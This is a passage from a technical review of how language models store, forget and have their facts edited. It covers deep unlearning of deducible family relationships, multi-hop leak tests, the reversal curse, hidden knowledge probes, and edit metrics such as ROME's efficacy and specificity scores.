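In RWKU, whether a question looks like it is about the target or an associate seems to depend as much on its wording as on the fact behind it. The question about the maiden name begins with "Stephen King's mother", so it looks like a question about him. If it gave only her name, it would look like a question about an associate.

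Jin and colleagues argue that choosing whole people as targets makes the boundary of the forgotten knowledge clear. It is certainly clearer than for their comparison, which is hazardous knowledge, but it still leaves a good deal to judgement. A sensible precaution is to write the rule down, have two people apply it separately, and report the scores for disputed facts on their own. (Editing raises a similar problem, since a new spouse may imply new in-laws.)

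### Working out an erased fact

Suppose a model has learned four facts: X's sister is Y, X's mother is M, Y's mother is M, and Y is a woman. If a developer removes only the first fact, it still follows from the other three. Removing any one of those three as well blocks the deduction.

Suppose the model also stores the fact that F is the father of both X and Y. The erased fact can then be deduced through either the mother or the father, so the developer has to block both routes.

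| Removed along with "X's sister is Y" | Facts removed in total |
|---|---|
| Y is a woman | 2 |
| One fact about M and one fact about F | 3 |
| All the supporting facts | 6 |

Removing all six facts removes more than necessary, because the developer could keep several of them and still block the deduction. With either of the other two options, if the model kept even one of the removed facts, it could make the deduction about the sister again. Researchers call such a set minimal. Minimal sets can differ in size, and the smallest one here has two facts.

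How much is removed matters because every removed fact is true and somebody may need it. Many of these facts are also about people who did not ask for anything to be removed. For example, the fact that Y's mother is M is about Y and M, not X.

Removing the smallest set of facts isn't always best. If the developer removes only the sister fact and Y's sex, the model still contains the fact that X and Y have the same parents, which implies that they are siblings, and Y's first name may well reveal Y's sex. If the secret is that the two are related at all, the target should be "X and Y are siblings", which requires removing at least three facts.

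Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a general definition. Let $K$ be the facts that the model holds, $R$ a list of rules for deducing facts from other facts, and $\Omega(K,R)$ everything in $K$ together with everything that follows from it. Removing a set of facts $U$ achieves deep unlearning of a fact $k$ if

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R)$$

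The definition requires that $k$ not follow from the facts that remain in the model. This requirement applies even if the model does no reasoning itself, because a person could ask it for those facts and infer $k$.

### What it costs to block a deduction

Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method on how much of a minimal set it removed and how much it spared of everything else. If $U$ is now the set of facts that the method actually removed, and $U^*$ stands for a minimal set, the scores are

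$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

Accuracy uses whichever minimal set gave the highest recall.

Suppose a method makes the model forget that X's sister is Y and that X's mother is M, but nothing else. The best match is the minimal set that contains those two facts and "X's father is F". The method has removed two of the three facts, so its recall is 0.67, and it has kept everything outside the set, so its accuracy is 1. But someone can still deduce that Y is X's sister from the facts about the father. Recall reaches 1 exactly when the remaining facts no longer imply that Y is X's sister.

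To test real methods, the researchers invented a family of 100 people over four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships. They considered using real people, but existing databases were too incomplete, and they had trouble finding prompts that reliably showed whether a model held a fact.

They trained four models on the data with questions such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" (father). Then they ran each unlearning method on 55 relationships, one at a time. Listing every minimal set can take too long, so they generated sets at random and found between 6 and 17 for more than half the facts.

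The table shows the average accuracy once a method had reached a recall of at least 0.8. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target fact until the copy has thoroughly memorised it, then subtracts the resulting change in the parameters. Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of words that such training would make more likely.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
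|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, hiding one relationship removed nearly a quarter of the model's other facts, or roughly 160 out of 700. Because the threshold was 0.8 and not 1, the relationship may still have been deducible from the remaining facts. Removing only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did it without a significant loss of accuracy.

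The damage was worst among facts of the same kind. When gradient ascent reached the recall threshold on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for birth years, birthplaces and jobs but was only about 0.6 for family relationships. The damage is therefore most likely to affect the associates whose facts a developer most needs to handle with care.

Some of the rules are doubtful outside this invented family. The paper's opening example treats Wyatt Ross as Camila Flores's child because her husband, Xavier Ross, is his father, but in a real family she could be his stepmother. As printed, two of the ten rules for deducing someone's child would also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, though this may be a misprint. If a rule is too broad, the benchmark requires the removal of facts that don't reveal anything.

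### Finding the supporting facts in a real model

Wu and colleagues knew every fact and rule in advance. For a real person, someone has to find the supporting facts first. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) proposes questioning the model about facts connected with the target fact, then having a second language model act as an adversary and judge how far those facts support it. This approach also allows for inferences that no strict rule would prove, such as that two people with the same rare surname and home town are probably related.

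Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, add a way to choose which supporting facts to remove, and test it on the Harry Potter novels. Removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may leave in the model the facts that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both. The method treats characters as points and facts as lines between them, and cuts every path from Ron to Ginny. It chooses the cuts that minimize the model's total confidence in the removed facts, so it tends to remove facts in which the model has low confidence.

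In an invented example, the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's mother. The minimum cut removes the two facts about Ginny, whose confidences total 1.3, and leaves both facts about Ron in the model.

Wang and colleagues chose 100 target facts for each of two models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and applied unlearning to all 100 at once. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. "Paths" is a score from 0 to 1 for how thoroughly unlearning broke the known routes to the target facts. "Nearby" is the share of questions about surrounding facts to which the model gave the same answer as before unlearning.

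| Facts removed | Qwen: paths | Qwen: nearby | Gemma: paths | Gemma: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Gemma got a perfect score for broken paths because the model itself had stopped working properly. It no longer gave the same answer to any nearby question, and its score on a reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero, though its MMLU score barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.738. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many more paths open. On Qwen, it caused slightly less forgetting and slightly less damage than removing everything.

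Qwen's score of 0.799 for removing only the targets seems high, since none of the supporting facts were supposed to be in the forget set. This may be partly because the model had to forget all 100 targets together, and one sibling relationship in a large family can be a clue to another. The result also depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they used LoRA instead of updating all the parameters, three of the five unlearning methods raised Qwen's average confidence in the supporting facts.

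A developer can only cut known paths. The search found at least one valid path for 93 per cent of Gemma's targets, but it found only 1,376 paths in total, compared with 2,794 in a graph that the researchers built from the novels. Forgetting also became less thorough as the number of targets grew. With the minimum cut on Qwen, the average score for broken paths fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

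### Questions that use the erased fact as a step

An evaluator can also ask a multi-hop question that a model should be able to answer only by using the erased fact, instead of asking for the clues that lead to it. If unlearning has really erased the identity of a film's director, the model shouldn't be able to name the director's country of citizenship.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) contains such questions, written from chains of up to three Wikidata facts, such as those linking a film to its director, then to a country, then to that country's capital. It also draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The benchmark covers 212 people, works, places and other subjects, with 1,614 questions to test forgetting. It includes direct questions, paraphrases and reverse questions as well as multi-hop ones.

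Dahal and colleagues test for damage by asking about other facts with the same subject. They accept a fact only if it comes from an unrelated group of relations and its value is more than three links from the erased one. For example, after the award someone won is erased, the model should still give their birthplace correctly. This makes the test clean but excludes the disputed cases close to the boundary. RWKU does include close associates, and on that benchmark the researchers' own unlearning method, NEDS, cut the average score for associates from 90.7 to 57.7.

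Their knowledge connectivity score, or KCS, is the average ROUGE-L recall over the paraphrases, reverse questions and multi-hop questions. They report how much it changes:

$$\Delta\text{KCS}=\text{KCS}_{\text{after}}-\text{KCS}_{\text{before}}$$

On Llama 3 8B the change was −0.18 for negative preference optimisation and −0.52 for NEDS, which combines that method with ordinary training on related facts. Dahal and colleagues conclude that NEDS removed the knowledge instead of hiding it.

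Their other measurements don't fit that conclusion well. After NEDS, the model's answers to direct questions shared no words with the correct ones, but it still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.94 before. A large fall in the connectivity score is also ambiguous, because a model that produced only gibberish would have the largest fall.

The average, like RWKU's overall score, hides differences between question types. After negative preference optimisation, Llama 3's recall fell from 0.89 to 0.59 on multi-hop questions but only from 0.90 to 0.79 on reverse questions. Mistral 7B's recall on multi-hop questions was 0.42 before unlearning, so its changes aren't directly comparable with Llama 3's.

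*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six unlearning methods on three models, using six kinds of multi-hop question, including some more complex than simple chains. The questions draw on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. GPT-4o wrote them without naming the erased fact, and other language models checked that each question broke down into the intended facts and had only one answer.

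The table illustrates the six kinds with the fact that Tom Cruise is a US citizen, using invented wording. The numbers are the percentage by which Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell, so higher means more forgetting. GA is gradient ascent, NPO is negative preference optimisation and RMU is representation misdirection.

| Kind of question | Example | GA | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Of which country is Tom Cruise a citizen? | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
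| Chain | On which continent is Tom Cruise's home country? | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| General rule | Citizens can vote in national elections. Where can Tom Cruise vote? | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Alias | Of which country is Thomas Cruise Mapother IV a citizen? | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Shared property | Of which country are Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt both citizens? | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 |
| Elimination | Tom Cruise is Canadian, Australian or American, but not Canadian or Australian. Which is he? | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 |
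| Negated consequence | Someone is not from North America. Could they be from Tom Cruise's home country? | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 |

The kind of question that is hardest to suppress varies with the unlearning method. Elimination questions were the most resistant to gradient ascent but among the least resistant to representation misdirection. In Qwen3 14B, PALU, a method that acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, cut accuracy on direct questions by 80.4 per cent, while accuracy on negated consequences rose slightly. An evaluator who used only direct questions would have thought that PALU worked well.

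A correct answer to a multi-hop question isn't always a leak, though. The elimination question in the table contains its own answer, so a model with no information about Tom Cruise could get it right. A model that retains only the fact that he is a Hollywood actor can guess North America. Guessing also limits how far the scores can fall. On questions with four options, a drop from 90 per cent accuracy to chance (25 per cent) counts as a fall of only 72 per cent. Qian and colleagues compare each model with its original version, not with a reference model, so their scores don't correct for this.

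A wrong answer can also mislead, because a model can fail a question that combines several facts if it has lost any one of them or become worse at reasoning. The evaluator should therefore also ask about the other facts separately ("On which continent is the United States?") and ask the same kinds of questions about people the unlearning was not supposed to affect.

### Was a deducible fact ever private?

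If anyone can deduce a fact from public facts, it may never have been private, and a developer may have little reason to work so hard to hide it. Jin et al. and Dahal et al. both say their benchmarks raise no privacy concerns because the information in them is publicly available. When public records name M as the mother of both X and Y, hiding their relationship in a language model protects X very little, and it may also remove facts about Y and M that they would rather the model kept.

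The usual definition of unlearning gives this objection some support. A reference model trained on everything except the statement that X's sister is Y would still have learned who their mothers are, and anyone could still deduce from this that Y is X's sister. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than behaving like the reference model. Someone who wants the extra protection has to put the supporting facts in the forget set too, and needs a reason to do so.

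A public fact isn't necessarily easy to find. Suppose a birth notice in one local newspaper names M as X's mother, and an obituary in another names her as Y's mother. Few people would see both, but a model trained on both can supply the two facts in a minute. European law draws a similar distinction for search engines, since a page removed from the results for someone's name stays online. Dahal and colleagues expect even little-known people to have enough recorded connections, such as an employer and a location, for unlearning methods that rely on related facts. A stranger could use the same connections to infer other facts about the person.

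The objection also assumes that the supporting facts are public, and a benchmark that starts from whatever the model knows doesn't check this. If M gave Y up for adoption and the model learned her name from a leaked file, the relationship never followed from public facts. The objection doesn't help when the conclusion is false either. If the facts a model knows wrongly suggest that a stepson is a son, the people concerned have a complaint about accuracy, whether or not those facts are public.

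On balance, the objection is convincing for celebrities and much weaker for private people. An evaluator can test it in each case by looking for every supporting fact without the model, using ordinary searches and a fixed time limit. If the evaluator finds all the facts, there is good reason not to count the deduction as a failure. If one fact appears only in the model's answers, it is the obvious one to remove, even if another choice would give a smaller set.

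## What the answers reveal about how facts are stored

A model that doesn't correctly answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" may never have learned the fact, or may have stored it in a form that this question doesn't retrieve. It may also have learned to decline, or to say something false, whenever someone asks about him. The score is the same in every case, and asking more questions often can't distinguish between them. Experiments that control what a model learns, or measure its internal activity, show that all of these happen. They also show how much an evaluator can infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers.

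### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it failed to name Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) argue that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

Their clearest evidence comes from training GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact was worded in 30 ways. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions correctly.

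| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is low partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Larger models did no better in reverse, and neither did models that were also trained on other facts in both orders. The correct name was no more probable than a random one. Unlike in the earlier example of Stephen King's birthplace, the probabilities show no trace of a fact that the model can state in the other direction.

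Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it may do so by adding information about B to the model's internal representation of A, which wouldn't necessarily lead the model to produce A after B. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem isn't an inability to reason.

To test GPT-4 on real people, the researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked it for their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward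 direction. On those pairs, its success rate was 100 per cent forward and 33 per cent in reverse.

There are several objections to the celebrity test, some of which Berglund and colleagues raise. They couldn't see GPT-4's training data, so they don't know which name came first when it stated each fact. Slightly different prompts might have produced better scores. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers tested Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, and found that they too were much better at naming parents than children. The reverse question also starts from an obscure name, which might belong to several people, and models recall less about obscure people anyway, so the test mixes the effect of direction with the effect of fame. The experiment with invented people avoids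 this problem and is better evidence.

The size of the effect depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reverse task for GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps in text, and 0 per cent for Llama. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because even in trillions of tokens many facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

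GPT-4's 33 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how current models perform. Llama 3 8B, released a year after GPT-4, did well on Dahal and colleagues' reverse questions before unlearning, though those questions cover different facts. A model that writes out its reasoning first may also be able to answer such questions by listing likely sons and recalling each one's mother.

Reverse questions need their own baseline. If a model could name Pfeiffer's son before unlearning and still can afterward, it still links the two people, even if it no longer names Cruise's mother.

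### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model can also memorise a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people, each with a six-sentence biography giving their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and worked at Meta.

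They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of them. They then tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of question about the other half. This rules out the possibility that a model had seen the test questions before, which is hard to exclude with a model trained on the web.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
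|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, repeated with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different wording, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five in different wording, with the facts in different orders | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, they predicted the fact's first token more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet they could answer hardly any questions about those facts. A larger model trained on each person's biography 1,350 times did no better. The exception was the birth date, which models got right about a third of the time, probably because it always came straight after the name.

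Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a person's employer, from a model's internal activity. In models trained on one biography per person, a probe that read the activity just after the name could predict the employer only about 2 per cent of the time. The employer became predictable only when the text was about to mention it. The model in effect learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. A question containing only her name therefore lacked the details the model needed to recall her employer. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

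This matters most for the private individual mentioned on a single web page, whom Maini and colleagues had in mind when they designed *TOFU*. A model might complete a sentence from that page and still fail every direct question about the person, so an evaluator who asked only questions would conclude that the model knew nothing. *TOFU* can't show this problem because it trains the model on questions and answers, the same form that the test uses.

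The problem is probably smaller in commercial models than in this experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent even with one biography each. Including varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one. Web data contains many questions and much varied writing about celebrities, so a large model may be better than these small ones at answering questions about someone described on only one page.

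A gap between question formats can have more than one explanation. After refusal training, Llama 3 did much better on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions than on its direct ones, even though it could answer both at baseline.

### Recognising a name before recalling the facts

Some models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, separate from any particular fact about the person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this signal with sparse autoencoders, simple networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

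Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a subject as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then looked for components that were active for one group but not the other. One component responded to known names such as LeBron James, and another to unfamiliar ones such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. Both distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four types, and the components that did this most clearly were in the middle layers of the network.

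To test whether the signals affected the answers, the researchers changed them. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Preventing the model from producing that signal sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

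Strengthening a signal in this way doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model that refuses to discuss a famous player still holds everything it held before. A refusal after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a fact is gone, because the training may have done little more than make the model treat a familiar name as unfamiliar.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a signal that suppresses this default and lets the model answer. The default stays on for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

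The same error can happen without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but has stored nothing else about the person, the signal may still suppress the default, and Claude then invents a plausible answer. This is one way a chatbot can write a false biography, and it might explain what ChatGPT wrote about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. But ChatGPT is a different company's model, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

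Unlearning could lead to this error. If training removes the facts about Stephen King but the model still recognizes his name, it might answer questions about him incorrectly instead of declining to answer. Jin and colleagues observed that models tended to give wrong answers after gradient ascent, which would fit this explanation, but their study didn't measure recognition.

Asking a model whether it knows someone is no substitute for measuring the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked a Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for subjects it did not know.

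### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model may hold a fact and still fail to produce it in a thousand attempts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in models that had not undergone editing or unlearning.

They treat knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect a set of candidate answers, score every candidate, and compare each correct one with each incorrect one:

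$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

The score can come from outside or inside the model. The external scores are the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

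One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Ranking by probability put the correct candidate first in three pairs, asking the model to check each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

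The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Averaged over three models, $K$ was 40 per cent higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score (for example, 0.70 against 0.50). The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and only 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B, which was comparatively good at checking answers when asked.

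For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer although the model had never produced it. Failure to produce a fact in 1,000 samples therefore does not prove that the fact is absent from the model.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only three, and a better one might reveal some of the "hidden" facts. They also used only one wording of each question and tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

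Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on who wants the fact. A stranger who asks a chatbot for the name of someone's spouse can't use a correct answer that the model never gives. Someone who can download the model and has a short list of possible spouses may be able to use it to rank them. An evaluator with only text access can try a simpler version of this by asking the model to check proposed answers as well as supply its own. In every setting Gekhman and colleagues tested, asking the model to check an answer revealed more than the answer's probability did.

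### How the model gets from a name to a fact

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the model's internal representation of every token. In researchers' rough account of how a model recalls a fact, early layers combine the parts of a name, such as "Stephen" and "King", and gather information about the person at the name's last token. Later layers pick out the requested attribute and move it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

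Ferrando and colleagues found this pattern in two Gemma 2 models. They ran a model on a prompt with a known name and on another with an unknown name, copied pieces of internal activity from the first run into the second, and measured how much each piece restored the first run's prediction. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the parts of the network that extract attributes attended less to the name, so the signal appears to interfere at the later stage.

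This account helps explain the other experiments. If a model gathers King's attributes when it reads his name, it may not gather "Stephen King" when it reads "Portland". A model trained on a single biography may fail because the facts never became attached to the name.

Jin and colleagues tested whether it matters which layers an unlearning method changes. They trained four neighbouring layers of Llama 3 at a time and froze the rest. Training the earliest layers made the model forget more about the target person, without affecting what it knew about that person's associates.

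They offer two possible explanations. Early layers may store more factual knowledge, in which case training them removes the facts more directly. Or the training may distort the meaning of words connected with the target, so the model no longer connects the name "Stephen King" with facts it still stores.

The difference matters to someone who wants the facts erased, but the benchmark's scores fit either explanation. A next step would be to ask questions that avoid his name. If the model still answered questions about "the author of *Carrie*", that would show the facts had survived. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because the training might have distorted "Carrie" as well.

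### Checking whether unlearning changes the right parameters

Researchers can directly check whether an unlearning method has changed the parameters that hold a fact only if they know which parameters those are, and in an ordinary model nobody knows. Several techniques are meant to locate them, but researchers can test these techniques only against one another, and all of them may be wrong. Earlier studies also found that targeting the parameters a technique had identified was not the reason editing or unlearning succeeded.

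In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solve this by choosing in advance which parameters will store the facts. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on details of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the parameters available for the experiment. Training text about a person could change only the parameters assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the parameters. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set.

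After unlearning, each parameter was scored by how much it had changed, or by how far the change reversed what the model had learned. Localisation precision is the probability that a random parameter from the forget groups' share scores higher than a random one from elsewhere. A value of 1 means every parameter in that share scores higher than every parameter outside it, and 0.5 means the method changed parameters indiscriminately.

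For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods was SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, with a precision of only 0.515. Judged by the model's answers, however, SimNPO produced almost as much forgetting as OracleGrad, a comparison method that applies gradient difference only to the forget groups' parameters, which the researchers identified for it. That restriction explains OracleGrad's precision of 0.915, but the method also preserved other knowledge well.

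A precision near 0.5 doesn't prove that the facts are still there. A method that changed every parameter heavily would also score about 0.5, and it might well destroy the facts. The researchers therefore trained the altered models a little further on other invented people's details, prompted them 200 times, and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten people had their details leaked at least once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many more.

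Greater precision did not always make removal more lasting. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Knowing where a fact is stored seems to help, but a less precise method may work as well for some kinds of fact.

LACUNA's models are also unusual because their facts are confined to known parameters. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary training, which has no such restriction, may spread a fact too widely for anyone to locate. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to particular parameters from the start. Developers would have to recognise the sensitive text before training, and the method wouldn't help someone like Holmen, because the false claim that he was convicted probably never appeared in the training data.

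## Judging whether an edit worked

After a successful edit, the model should give the new answer, even when the question is reworded. It should also keep its facts about other people and change whatever else depends on the edited fact.

### One edit, three scores

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) prints a test record about Selma Kurz, an Austrian soprano. The edit changes the city where she worked from Vienna to London. The record comes from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 mostly false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compiled to test editing methods. They chose false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned them already. (Kurz did sing at Covent Garden, so London is less false than the benchmark assumes.)

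Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new value $o^*$ a higher probability than the old value $o^c$, on the same prompt $p$ that the editor used:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{mean}\;\mathbf{1}\left[P(o^*\mid p)>P(o^c\mid p)\right]$$

Generalisation, or PS, is the same share on paraphrases of the prompt. Specificity, or NS, uses prompts $p_n$ about other subjects for whom the old value is true, such as the philosopher Leibniz, who also worked in Vienna. Here the model should still prefer the old value:

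$$\mathrm{NS}=\mathrm{mean}\;\mathbf{1}\left[P(o^c\mid p_n)>P(o^*\mid p_n)\right]$$

The table scores the Kurz edit with invented probabilities and some invented prompts.

| Prompt | London | Vienna | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selma Kurz was employed in | 0.62 | 0.03 | Pass |
| Selma Kurz took up work in | 0.21 | 0.09 | Pass |
| The city where Selma Kurz worked was | 0.08 | 0.17 | Fail |
| Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of | 0.02 | 0.11 | Pass |
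| Sigmund Freud worked in the city of | 0.05 | 0.48 | Pass |
| Ludwig Boltzmann worked in the city of | 0.03 | 0.30 | Pass |
| Gustav Mahler worked in the city of | 0.24 | 0.20 | Fail |

Efficacy is 1, generalisation 0.5 and specificity 0.75. Meng and colleagues combine the three in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.75}}\approx 0.69$$

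Their own editing method, ROME, treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$ that represents the subject's name goes in, and a vector carrying facts about the subject comes out. ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new value, then changes the layer's weight matrix $W$ to

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

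Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the inputs this layer receives when the model processes Wikipedia text. To protect other facts, the edit uses $C$ to limit its effect on those inputs.

The table shows results, in per cent, for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. MEND trains a second network to convert ordinary training updates into more targeted ones. The version in the table was trained on CounterFact.

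| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already preferred the false value in more than a fifth of the records. It also failed a fifth of the specificity prompts, so ROME's specificity score of 75.4 is less than three points below the unedited model's.

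*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses a harder specificity test that puts the edited fact before the prompt. For Kurz, the full prompt would be "Selma Kurz was employed in London. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of". A model that has only learned to write "London" whenever Kurz comes up is more likely to fail this test.

None of the three scores covers what else the model writes about the person. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. ROME did not cause that error, but the model it edited wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. CounterFact has a separate consistency score, but it compares generated text with articles about subjects that really have the new property, so an invented medical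 career would, if anything, raise the score.

### Preferring the new value is easier than producing it

Suppose after the edit the model gives London a probability of 0.02, Vienna 0.01 and Berlin 0.40. The edit passes the efficacy test because London is more probable than Vienna, but the model will answer "Berlin" when asked where Kurz worked. *MetaKE* (2026) still describes comparing the old and new values as common practice. *SUIT* (2025) reports both kinds of score but puts generated answers in its main results, on the grounds that an edit is useful only if it appears in what the model writes.

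Tests that do check the wording of an answer often give the model help that no user could give. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary quiz questions. One edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The usual test gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one, a technique called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have begun with another first name, it is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola". The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives partial credit for each matching token.

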